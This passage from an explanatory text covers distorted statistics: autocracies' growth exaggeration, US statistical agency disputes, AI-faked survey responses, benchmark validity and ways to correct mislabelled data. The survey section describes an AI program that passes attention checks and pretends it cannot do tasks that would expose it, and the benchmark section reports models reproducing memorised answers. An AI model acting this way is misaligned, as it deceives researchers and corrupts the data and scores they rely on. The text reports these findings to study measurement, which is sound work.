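If democracies report honestly and autocracies exaggerate their growth by a proportion σ, the slope of reported growth against night-time lights is β for democracies and (1 + σ)β for autocracies. Dividing the second slope by the first gives 1 + σ, so researchers can estimate the exaggeration without knowing any country's true growth.

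Martínez used data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, with ratings of political freedom from Freedom House. For the same growth in lights, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies did. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the main estimates suggest that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. After 20 years at these rates, the economy would have grown by 49%, but the official figures would show 70%.

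The division works only if lights and true growth are related in the same way in both kinds of country. If one point of growth in lights corresponded to 35% more economic growth in autocracies, the slopes would differ by the same amount even if no government lied. For example, an autocracy might depend more on mining, which can grow without adding much light. Martínez checked a long list of such differences, including the structure of the economy and the level of development, and they didn't account for the gap.

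The pattern of the gap is stronger evidence than its size. The gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. Poor countries, for instance, can lose access to cheap World Bank loans if their reported incomes rise above a certain limit, and the gap appeared mainly after countries had passed that limit and no longer had a reason to look poor. It was also concentrated in investment and government spending, the parts of the accounts that rely most on information from the government. There was little sign of it in exports and imports, which a country's trading partners also record. If the gap came only from technical differences in how economies produce light, there would be no obvious reason for it to vary in these ways.

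Chan and colleagues object to using one slope for many countries. They cite evidence that the relationship between lights and GDP varies widely with factors such as latitude, access to electricity and how people use light at night. Their study uses a separate slope for each of 132 countries between 1992 and 2008. They describe the resulting estimates of manipulation as markedly smaller than those in earlier work, including a 2018 draft of Martínez's paper.

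In their own results, however, allowing for differences between countries changes little. With one slope for all countries, the most democratically accountable governments report growth 2.1 percentage points lower than the least accountable ones, given the same growth in lights. The difference is 1.9 points with a separate slope for each country. For corruption, the difference is 2.0 points either way. These figures come from a different model than Martínez's 35%, so they can't directly confirm or refute it.

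Giving each country its own slope can also hide the exaggeration it is meant to isolate. Suppose a dictatorship exaggerates growth by 35% every year. Its slope will be (1 + 0.35)β, and a researcher who attributes that slope to national differences will find nothing suspicious in its reports. Only changes in the exaggeration over time, such as an increase before an election, will still be detectable. A smaller estimate from this method could therefore mean that earlier studies overestimated the problem, or that the country slopes absorbed part of it. Night lights are good evidence that autocracies as a group overstate growth, but much weaker evidence about the exact amount, or about any one country in a given year.

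Chan and colleagues also found signs of manipulation in democracies. Governments tended to gain popularity after reporting more growth than night-time lights implied, and each extra percentage point went with about half a point more support in voting surveys. The researchers interpret this as a political reward for false figures, but voters may instead be rewarding real growth that the lights miss, such as office workers becoming more productive. The estimate also rests on only 89 observations.

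### Official statistics in the United States

On August 1, 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a weak jobs report that lowered earlier estimates of job growth in May and June by a total of 258,000. Trump said the figures were rigged, and the White House cited a history of large revisions as proof that the bureau was unreliable. Revisions are routine because many employers respond late, and large ones can be a sign of poor response rates as easily as bad faith. The administration published no evidence that anyone had altered the figures. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the firing groundless, but it showed the bureau's staff that their boss could be fired over an unwelcome number.

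A year later, critics made a similar accusation against the government. In August 2026 the Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (2026) reported that over 24,000 people who voted in 2020 were not citizens at the time. The bureau had linked a commercial voter file to federal records, including those of the immigration and Social Security agencies. It classified over 128 million voters as citizens and said more than 32 million records remained to be analyzed. Trump announced that the report "proves that over 24,000 Noncitizens voted illegally".

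The count depends on records being linked correctly. In NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026), Amy O'Hara, a former head of the bureau's center for research with administrative records, asks whether some matches join two different people with the same name. Michael Morse, a law professor who has studied voter files, adds that naturalization records can be missing or out of date, so a new citizen still appears to be a noncitizen. In a letter demanding that the bureau withdraw the report, House Oversight Democrats (2026) cite the president of the voter file's supplier, who said the file had no Social Security numbers.

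Even a very low error rate could account for all 24,000 apparent noncitizen voters, because they are only about one in 5,300 of the voters classified. If the matching wrongly marked one citizen in 5,000 as a noncitizen, it would produce about 25,600 apparent noncitizen voters even if no noncitizens had voted. The bureau says it counted only "high-confidence" matches, but the Democrats object that it doesn't define the term. O'Hara notes that the report doesn't discuss bias or measure uncertainty. The Associated Press fact check *Census Bureau report does not prove Trump's claim about noncitizen voting* (Goldin, 2026) also cites experts who think the method could have produced many false positives.

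The bureau checked the voter file against official state counts, and the file contained 146.7 million of the 159.9 million ballots counted, or 91.7%. But this check compares only totals, so it can't show whether individual people were linked correctly. It's also unclear which records the bureau could still analyze, because the 128 million voters classified and the 32 million "remaining" add up to roughly all the ballots cast, but about 13 million of those ballots aren't in the file.

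None of this shows that the true number is zero. The matching can also produce an undercount if it misses noncitizens or records them as citizens. But readers can't tell from the published figure whether it reflects a few thousand illegal votes or a few thousand bad matches. The figure is also small compared with the election margins. The report lists 1,100 noncitizen voters in Arizona, which Joe Biden won by about 10,500 votes, and 400 in Georgia, which he won by about 11,800.

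The way the report was produced adds to the suspicion. An unnamed employee told NPR that no career staff at the bureau had worked on it, and that the team included people affiliated with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. The report names no authors, which is unusual for the bureau. A Republican former election official, as well as Democrats, criticized the report. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Richer (2026) objected in *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations* that the bureau had never before studied whether individual voters in a particular election were eligible. The bureau says that its records make it uniquely capable of compiling statistics on election crime, and it traces its authority to do so to a 1902 law. The Democrats argue that this law covers only information collected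 in the census every ten years.

The day after the report came out, the bureau's parent agency, the Commerce Department, revised its rules on scientific integrity without announcing the change. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) found that the new version omits a promise from the January 2025 version that findings would not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". It also no longer lists protection from inappropriate influence among the hallmarks of scientific integrity. The department didn't answer NPR's questions about why it made the changes.

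The Department of Commerce's new rules, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), still forbid employees and political appointees from making up data, or from changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. The rules cite a 2025 executive order on "gold standard science", which the department says aims to rebuild public trust through rigorous, transparent and reproducible research. By this account, the government is raising standards. A voting report that omits its authors and error rates is hard to reconcile with that aim.

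Of the five methods of manipulation, the new rules clearly prohibit false entries but are much less clear about suppression. An official who held back an accurate but embarrassing report until after an election wouldn't have changed any data. Another federal rule, often called the Trust Regulation, still requires statistical agencies to produce data free from undue influence. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, told NPR that the Commerce Department had nevertheless removed "guardrails against political interference". Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users worries about the new procedure for complaints. Unless an agency has its own procedure, an officer chosen by the Commerce Secretary decides whether to investigate and picks five department employees to do it. Complaints about people who work directly under the Secretary go to the department's inspector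 general instead.

Weaker safeguards make manipulation easier, but they aren't evidence that it has happened. The economist Justin Wolfers harshly criticizes the change, which he says lets officials delay, bury or reword reports. But in *The Rules Changed. The Numbers Didn't* (2026), he tells readers to trust the figures the statistical agencies have published so far, because there is "absolutely no evidence they're fake". His one exception is the report on noncitizen voting.

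That is a reasonable conclusion for now, and it doesn't rest only on trust in the staff. A faked monthly jobs figure could conflict with the unemployment insurance records used to check it and with data from private payroll companies. Statistics without a reference figure are more exposed, because outsiders may have no way to notice that they are wrong.

### Survey answers from AI

Manipulating official statistics usually takes an insider, but a person may be able to manipulate an online survey just by answering it many times under different names. Doing this by hand is slow, and survey companies have long used simple traps to catch people who click at random. An attention check, for example, may tell respondents to select "strongly disagree" to show that they are reading.

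Sean Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI program to test these defenses. The program is given a made-up person's age, education, income and other traits, and answers every question as that person might. It spends a plausible time reading, moves the mouse, and types its answers letter by letter, making and correcting mistakes. It passed 99.8% of attention checks. Some researchers instead use tasks that are easy for an AI but hard for most people, such as quoting a long passage of the US Constitution from memory. The program usually pretended that it couldn't do these tasks.

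A completed survey cost Westwood about five cents, while a human respondent might be paid $1.50, so anyone with access to a survey that pays participants could make a profit. Someone with a political aim wouldn't need many fakes, since between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from before the 2024 election. In a poll of 1,500 people with a lead of one percentage point, the leader is ahead by 15 people, so 16 fake supporters of the other candidate reverse the result, though a careful reader would treat a one-point lead as a tie anyway. Larger shifts take more fakes, but not many more. If 5% of all respondents are fake and give the same answer, a true 50% becomes 52.5%.

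Fake answers distort estimates of rare opinions and experiences more than estimates of common ones. If 1% of people have had some unusual experience, but 4% of survey responses are fake and half of those say yes, the survey will show about 3%. Careless and dishonest humans already cause errors like this. In a Pew Research Center test, 12% of adults under 30 in a survey open to volunteers claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

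Westwood showed what such a program can do, but not how many are used in real surveys. That number is hard to estimate because researchers can count only the fake respondents they detect. There is better evidence on real people who use AI to help them answer. In a study by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, about a third of participants from Prolific, a platform that supplies paid volunteers for research, said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Such answers may still reflect people's real opinions, but they tend to sound more alike, which hides differences between people.

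Stricter checks can also reject real people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are fake, and a new check catches 90% of the fakes but also rejects 5% of the real respondents. It removes 45 fakes and about 48 real people. If those people are mostly older or less comfortable with computers, the check reduces false answers but introduces selection bias. Because AI models keep improving, a check that catches 90% of fakes this year may catch far fewer next year.

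Controlling who can take part is more promising than examining the answers. If a survey company mails invitations to addresses drawn at random, a stranger with a thousand invented identities can't join, and the company can confirm that someone lives at each address. Such surveys are slower and more expensive than those open to volunteers, and a genuine panel member can still paste the questions into a chatbot.

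## Do AI benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for?

An *AI benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. Companies that build these models usually publish the scores customers judge them by, so they have some of the same incentives as officials who report their own city's pollution. But scores can mislead even when everyone is honest. Many benchmarks are named for a broad ability, such as reasoning, that nobody can observe directly.

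### From an ability to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GSM8K, a popular math benchmark for language models, which are AI models that read and write text. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning by having models solve grade-school word problems. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the one in the answer key. People then use the share of correct answers to judge how well the model reasons.

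Each of these steps can go wrong. The tasks may not represent the ability being tested. Students take the AIME, an American math exam, without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such questions wouldn't predict its results with larger numbers, on which language models make more mistakes.

An answer key can contain mistakes or conflict with the instructions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave models the bAbI test and told them to reply in a single word. For 52 of the 1,000 questions, the answer key gave a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that followed the instruction lost the point. On these questions, 47 models got every answer wrong.

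A scoring rule can also make one trait look like another. The WMDP benchmark tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model could score low because it was cautious, even if it knew the answers.

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers, a problem called *contamination*. When researchers tested models on new questions similar to GSM8K's, scores fell significantly, probably because the models had seen the original questions. A popular test also loses its value because developers keep whatever methods raise the score. Over time, their models become suited to that test even if nobody trains on its questions, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

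### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how common such weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a list of questions about each.

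Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks that could test the ability, so every score has some random error. If a model can solve half of all such tasks, its score on 100 randomly chosen ones will typically be off by 5 percentage points. A model that scores 52% may therefore be no better than one that scores 48%.

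Adding tasks reduces this error but doesn't help if the tasks are of the wrong kind. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% relied entirely on tasks chosen because they were easy to get (convenience samples), and another 27.0% relied on them partly. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions concerned something people disagree about, such as harmlessness. About half (53.4%) of the articles gave some evidence of construct validity.

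These percentages are approximate because they depend on the experts' judgment. For 46 articles that two experts reviewed independently, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random answers would give. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference. A benchmark with gaps in its documentation can still be useful. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade school math, although its creators didn't analyze the models' errors or hold back a secret set of questions. They are more doubtful that its scores measure logical reasoning in general.

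### Comparing the rankings

Reading an article can show whether its authors defended their benchmark, but not what the benchmark measures. Desai and colleagues therefore analyzed benchmark scores. They adapted the principles of convergent and discriminant validity, which say that tests of the same thing should agree, and should agree more closely than tests of different things. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for aspects of safety such as bias and privacy, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured.

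The researchers calculated a rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, the correlation is 0.8 if two benchmarks rank five models identically except that the top two are swapped and the bottom two are swapped. The researchers kept 48 benchmarks after excluding four on which the best models scored hardly better than the median model and four on which the ranking depended on whether models wrote answers in the expected format.

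Scores on capability tests with the same stated aim correlated fairly consistently. But scores on reasoning tests correlated with scores on knowledge tests about as strongly as with each other, and of the four capabilities, only summarization was distinct from the others. Scores on safety tests with the same stated aim often didn't correlate. Many correlations between tests of bias, refusing dangerous requests and detecting unsafe text were close to zero or negative even within the same category, so a model that scores well on one bias test may score badly on another.

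The researchers also checked individual answers. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that an AI model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single ability for each AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared how well the two versions predicted held-back answers using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is rated more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of only 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning tests. The labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" therefore don't seem to separate two different abilities, at least in these tests.

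The method can detect a difference between abilities when there is one. Models that did well on tests of refusing dangerous requests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, which measure how often a model turns down harmless requests. For pairs of these two kinds of test, modeling separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062.

Two tests can also agree because they are scored the same way. Some benchmarks use multiple choice, some compare short answers with a key, and some have another AI model judge longer answers. Sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a stated aim. When the researchers distinguished only between tests with an AI judge and all others, a shared aim no longer predicted greater agreement. Similarly, risk scores can agree with one another because they all count arrests.

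Weak agreement between safety tests doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because bias may have several separate parts. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns, similarly adds up five signs that need not be correlated. But if bias does have separate parts, a single test can't support a claim that a model is "unbiased".

### A bias test that follows reasoning

In one question from the bias benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also have reasoned badly.

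Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The average correlation, ignoring the sign, was 0.15 higher for reasoning tests (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies releasing a new model often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a developer could announce progress on bias when only the model's reasoning has improved.

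A second fairness test, part of a benchmark called DecodingTrust, has the opposite problem. A model uses a person's race, gender, age and education to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and it loses points if its predictions differ between groups. A model whose predictions reflect actual inequality more accurately may score worse.

BBQ accuracy may simply follow general ability, which reasoning tests also reflect, rather than have a special link with reasoning. Larger and newer models do better on most tests, and Desai and colleagues didn't remove this general advantage before comparing rankings. Either way, BBQ accuracy is a poor measure of bias alone.

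### Separating ability from size

Suppose a school tests children aged 6 to 12 in reading, arithmetic and the long jump. Older children do better at all three, so the scores are correlated, and an analyst who didn't know the children's ages might conclude that a single talent explains all three. Size has a similar effect on language models' scores. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

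*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the two main ways of extracting abilities from benchmark scores both produce a main measure of ability that mostly reflects model size. Psychologists use latent factor models, which explain many scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. Their main measure reflects size because they don't account for size separately. Computer scientists use observational scaling laws, which compress the scores into a few numbers and use those to predict results on other tasks. This method doesn't account for measurement error, so it also treats the quirks of particular benchmarks as abilities.

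Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two. In outline, it has two layers:

ability = part explained by size + remaining part

score = weighted sum of abilities + measurement error

If two AI models of the same size score differently on several logic tests but not on language tests, size can't explain the difference, so it can be treated as a difference in logical ability. Kearns fitted a statistical model based on this reasoning to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection. The dominant factor that had seemed to represent size disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the scaling-law method did.

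This summarizes scores better, but those predictions were for other benchmark scores, so they can't show that an estimated ability is useful outside tests. Kearns also hopes that combining many flawed benchmarks will give reliable estimates because their errors average out. The errors won't average out if questions from most of the benchmarks are in the training data, or if a shared format always favors the same models.

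### Repairing real software

Programming benchmarks can come closer to actual work than most others do. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one built from 500 problems that programmers had reported in 12 open-source projects. A model gets a project's code and a description of the problem, and has to change the code to fix it. The changed code must then pass two sets of tests the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code, and the other checks that nothing else has broken.

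OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and removed those they found unclear or unfair. Developers came to routinely report scores on it when announcing new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for abandoning it.

First, many tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one case, the hidden tests used a function called "get_annotation" that the description never mentioned, so a working repair with a different name failed. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests covered three. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and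 a model that failed all 82 flawed problems but solved all the rest would score 83.6%, which left little room to measure real progress.

Second, models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning referred to the later software version that introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of some official fixes. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. This shows that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how many points each gained as a result.

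The two flaws make each other worse. A bad test lowers the scores of models that have to work out the repair more than the score of a model that remembers the original repair. Because the error differs between models, even their ranking is unreliable.

Scores also depend on the test setup. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools and token limits it gives models. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly, although neither the models nor the problems had changed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

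OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew its support after finding that about 30% of the tasks were flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

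The maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes to merge into the shared code, may reject code that passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would not have merged roughly half. The comparison with human contributors is somewhat harsh, because the AI models could not revise a rejected change as a human could.

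The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around this standard. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that maintainers of 36 projects helped create 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. A maintainer lists the criteria for a good solution and marks some as "blockers", which would stop a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

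The criteria cover more than whether the code works. One check runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code doesn't detect the fault. Another limits how much of the project a solution may change. An AI model judges qualities such as readability. Another tool adapts the hidden tests to the names a solution uses, which should prevent failures like the one over "get_annotation". In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that printed warnings correctly but failed a blocker, because it sent only the first line of each long warning through the new function it had been told to use. A later change to that function could have separated the first line of a warning from the rest.

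Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps this definition of success but adds projects, stricter criteria and larger tasks. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. All six models in Cognition's comparison scored lower than they did on version 1.1, some by far more than others.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
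|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to last. A month earlier, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had promoted it with its score on version 1.1. The announcement also reports results on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. SWE-2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 92.8% to 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but lost by 27.3% to 57.9% on version 4. It isn't clear from the scores alone whether SWE-2 suits the older tests unusually well or is weaker at harder jobs, which the older tests didn't include.

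A score of 45.5% also doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the changes. If 60% of a model's solutions passed every blocker and those met 76% of the weighted criteria on average, the score would be about 46%. Maintainers write down in advance what they would accept, and software, rather than a maintainer, checks each solution against those criteria. A FrontierCode score is therefore still a proxy for the maintainers' decision, though a closer one than passing tests.

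Outsiders can't easily check how close it is because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates that version "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but they describe it in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted and in another as fewer errors of any kind.

### What rising scores can tell us

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that capability tests with very different questions rank models in similar orders, which would be unlikely if each test measured only its own peculiarities. Models have also become more useful as their scores have risen. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, writes that AI has made software engineers "dramatically more productive", and OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress at first. Programmers would have had little reason to give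 AI more of their work if higher scores came only from memorized answers.

This is good evidence that benchmarks track broad improvement over several years. It is weaker evidence about any particular ability, because a model that is better in general would score higher on every test. This limitation is serious for safety benchmarks because, if a bias score mostly follows general ability, each new generation of models will look less biased even if nobody has worked on bias.

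Agreement across a wide range of models is also weak evidence of agreement among the best few. The models in Desai and colleagues' study ranged from half a billion parameters to 685 billion. Suppose a test's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with real usefulness across such a range. If error is independent of usefulness, the squared correlation, 0.81, is the share of the scores' variance that comes from usefulness. With the variance of usefulness set to 1, the error variance must be about 0.23. If the standard deviation of usefulness among leading models is only a fifth as large, its variance shrinks to 0.04 while the error variance stays the same, and the correlation falls to about 0.38. A benchmark that easily distinguishes a small model from a large one can therefore be a poor guide to which of two leading models to buy.

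A company facing that choice could have its own programmers review changes from both models, as METR did with maintainers. That would measure what the company cares about, but it would take a lot of reviewing. Even with 50 changes from each model, if approval rates were near 50%, the measured difference between the models would typically be off by 10 percentage points.

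## Can distortion be detected and corrected?

The same records can come from very different situations, so analysts need information from outside the dataset to detect or correct a distortion, and a correction is only as good as that information.

### One figure, many possible truths

Suppose a screening test flags 12% of a population as having a disease. Let π be the share who really have it, s the test's sensitivity, and f its false positive rate, the share of healthy people it flags by mistake. Then

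0.12 = πs + (1 − π)f

because the flagged people are either true cases or healthy people flagged in error. Solving for the true rate gives

π = (0.12 − f) / (s − f)

Suppose 12% of people test positive for a disease. If the test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, the true rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. If it detects only 60% of cases but never flags a healthy person, the true rate is 0.12/0.60, or 20%. Testing another million people would only confirm the 12%, which is consistent with both true rates.

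A quantity is *identifiable* if the data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. The true rate isn't identifiable from the 12% alone, but it is once s and f are known. Partial knowledge of s and f narrows the true rate to a range. For example, if the test catches at least 60% of cases and clears at least 95% of healthy people, the true rate is between 7.4% and 20%.

The data can rule out some assumptions about the test's error rates. For example, assuming that the test flags 15% of healthy people and 90% of sick ones gives a true rate of −4%, which is impossible. But the data can't show which of the remaining assumptions is right, and small differences between them affect the estimate. If the test clears 97% of healthy people instead of 95%, the estimate rises from 8.2% to 10.3%. An analyst who borrows the error rates from another hospital's study may therefore produce a corrected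 estimate that is still wrong.

### Checking a total, and checking a few people

A *reference figure* is an independent measurement of the quantity a dataset describes. Official vaccination counts were the reference for the American surveys, and automatic monitors provided one for the pollution levels Chinese cities reported. Comparing a dataset with a reference figure shows the total error, if the reference is accurate and really measures the same thing. Analysts can also use the comparison to correct later figures, but only while the distortion stays the same.

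As with the diabetes codes, we can learn little about individuals from a correct total. If a reliable register shows that 8.2% of people have the disease, a test that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people would flag about 12% of the population. So would a test that catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 7.7% of healthy people. But 62% of the people flagged by the first test would be sick, compared with 41% for the second.

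Researchers can estimate the error in a large dataset by measuring a small sample properly. Suppose a test flags 12% of a million people as having a disease. Researchers pick 500 of them at random and examine each one thoroughly. The test flagged 63 of the 500 (12.6%), but the examinations find the disease in only 44 (8.8%). The test's rate is 3.8 points too high in the sample, so the researchers subtract 3.8 points from the 12% and estimate that 8.2% of the million have the disease.

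This estimate would typically be off by about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.2 if the researchers ignored the test and used only the 500 examinations. A more accurate test would help more. If it were wrong about only 1% of people, the typical error would be about 0.4 points.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) describes a family of methods based on this idea, including prediction-powered inference. These methods need no assumptions about the cheap measurement's errors, which can be large, one-sided or related to anything else in the data. But researchers must control who is examined and give everyone a known chance of selection. For example, a hospital that examines only the people its test has flagged cannot learn how many cases the test missed.

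The careful measurement also has to be accurate, which is doubtful when experts disagree as often as the reviewers of the Tasmanian emergency codes did. Some constructs have no such measurement at all. For example, no examination can show how much a particular patient would gain from extra care, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it.

### Why 95% accuracy may not be enough

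Social scientists increasingly use language models to label large collections of text, and then analyze the labels as if they were correct. Egami and Shin warn that this can seriously bias the results even when over 90% of the labels are right. The bias depends on how the errors are related to the other variables in the analysis.

Suppose researchers compare 1,000 television advertisements with 1,000 Facebook advertisements, and 200 of each promote a candidate rather than attack an opponent. A model labels every television advertisement correctly but wrongly marks 100 of the Facebook ones as promotional. It labels 95% of the advertisements correctly, yet it makes promotion look 50% more common on Facebook than on television.

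Egami and Shin propose a correction for cases where researchers have no correct labels. It needs at least three imperfect measurements of the same thing, for instance from three language models. A simpler case with two models that miss some texts but never give false alarms shows how comparing measurements can help. Suppose model A flags 12% of texts, model B flags 10%, and both flag the same 6%. A has caught 60% of the texts that B flagged. If the two models miss texts independently, A also catches 60% of all the texts it should flag, so the true rate is 12/0.60, or 20%.

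If the models can also give false alarms, researchers have more unknowns to estimate. They need the true rate, as well as a sensitivity and a false positive rate for each measurement. They can observe only how often each combination of answers occurs, such as "yes, yes, no".

| Yes-or-no measurements | Independent proportions observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
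| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Three measurements give just enough equations to solve for the unknowns, but the equations don't determine which of the two groups of texts is the "yes" group. Researchers can settle this by assuming that at least one model outputs "yes" more often when the true answer is yes than when it is no.

The method then applies the formula from the 12% example to each label. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, a "yes" becomes (1 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 1.12, and a "no" becomes about −0.06. These values make no sense for a single text, but they average out to the right rate. If M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the corrected labels from three models, the method combines them as

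M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

For ordinary zeros and ones, this combination is a majority vote. Applying it to the corrected values mostly cancels out small mistakes in the estimated error rates. If each corrected label is off by 0.05 on average, the combination is off by less than 0.01.

### When the labelers make the same mistakes

The calculation works only if the models' errors are independent. Suppose A and B both tend to miss sarcastic texts, and so agree on 9% instead of 6%. These shared mistakes make both models look more accurate than they are. A now seems to catch 90% of what it should, and the estimated rate falls from 20% to 13.3%.

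Egami and Shin relax this assumption by letting error rates depend on recorded features of each text, such as its length or a numerical summary of its content. This allows two models to both do worse on long texts, as long as their errors are otherwise unrelated. The assumption still fails if the models share a weakness that the recorded features don't capture, perhaps because their training data overlapped. Egami and Shin therefore recommend using models from different companies, varied prompts, and human labelers who can't see the models' answers. Researchers can treat several models from one family as a single measurement, but they then need two others.

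A fourth measurement provides a check on the assumption, because there are then more equations than unknowns and different sets of three should give about the same answer. If they don't, something is wrong, but the assumption could be false even if they do, since all four models might share the same weakness. The method also recovers whatever the measurements have in common, which may not be the construct, as with risk scores that all count arrests.

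In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, a majority vote among the three best sets of labels missed the true difference between Facebook and television by 14% on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 1.8% of runs. The new method had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true value in 94.8% of runs. But the simulation generated independent errors, so it tests the mathematics and not whether real language models make independent errors.

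For a more realistic test, Egami and Shin used 1,412 online complaints from a study of whether Chinese officials hide accusations against themselves from their superiors. According to expert labels, the odds that a complaint was passed to superiors were 65% lower if it accused officials of a prefecture, a large administrative district.

| Labels used | Estimated reduction in the odds | How often the 95% interval contained the expert result |
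|---|---|---|
| One language model at a time | 32% to 85% | 15% to 57% |
| Three language models, new method | 57% | 86% |
| Language models plus 500 expert labels | 72% | 98% |

The new method was much better than trusting any one model. Its intervals still missed the true value more often than they should have, which suggests that the models shared some errors. If researchers seriously doubt that the errors are independent, Egami and Shin advise them to collect at least a few correct labels, which they can combine with the new method.

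### How wrong would the data have to be?

Often nobody has a second measurement. Analysts can then use *sensitivity analysis* to find how large a distortion would have to be to overturn a conclusion. They assume that no more than a certain share of the records are wrong, find the highest and lowest results compatible with that assumption, and repeat the calculation with larger shares.

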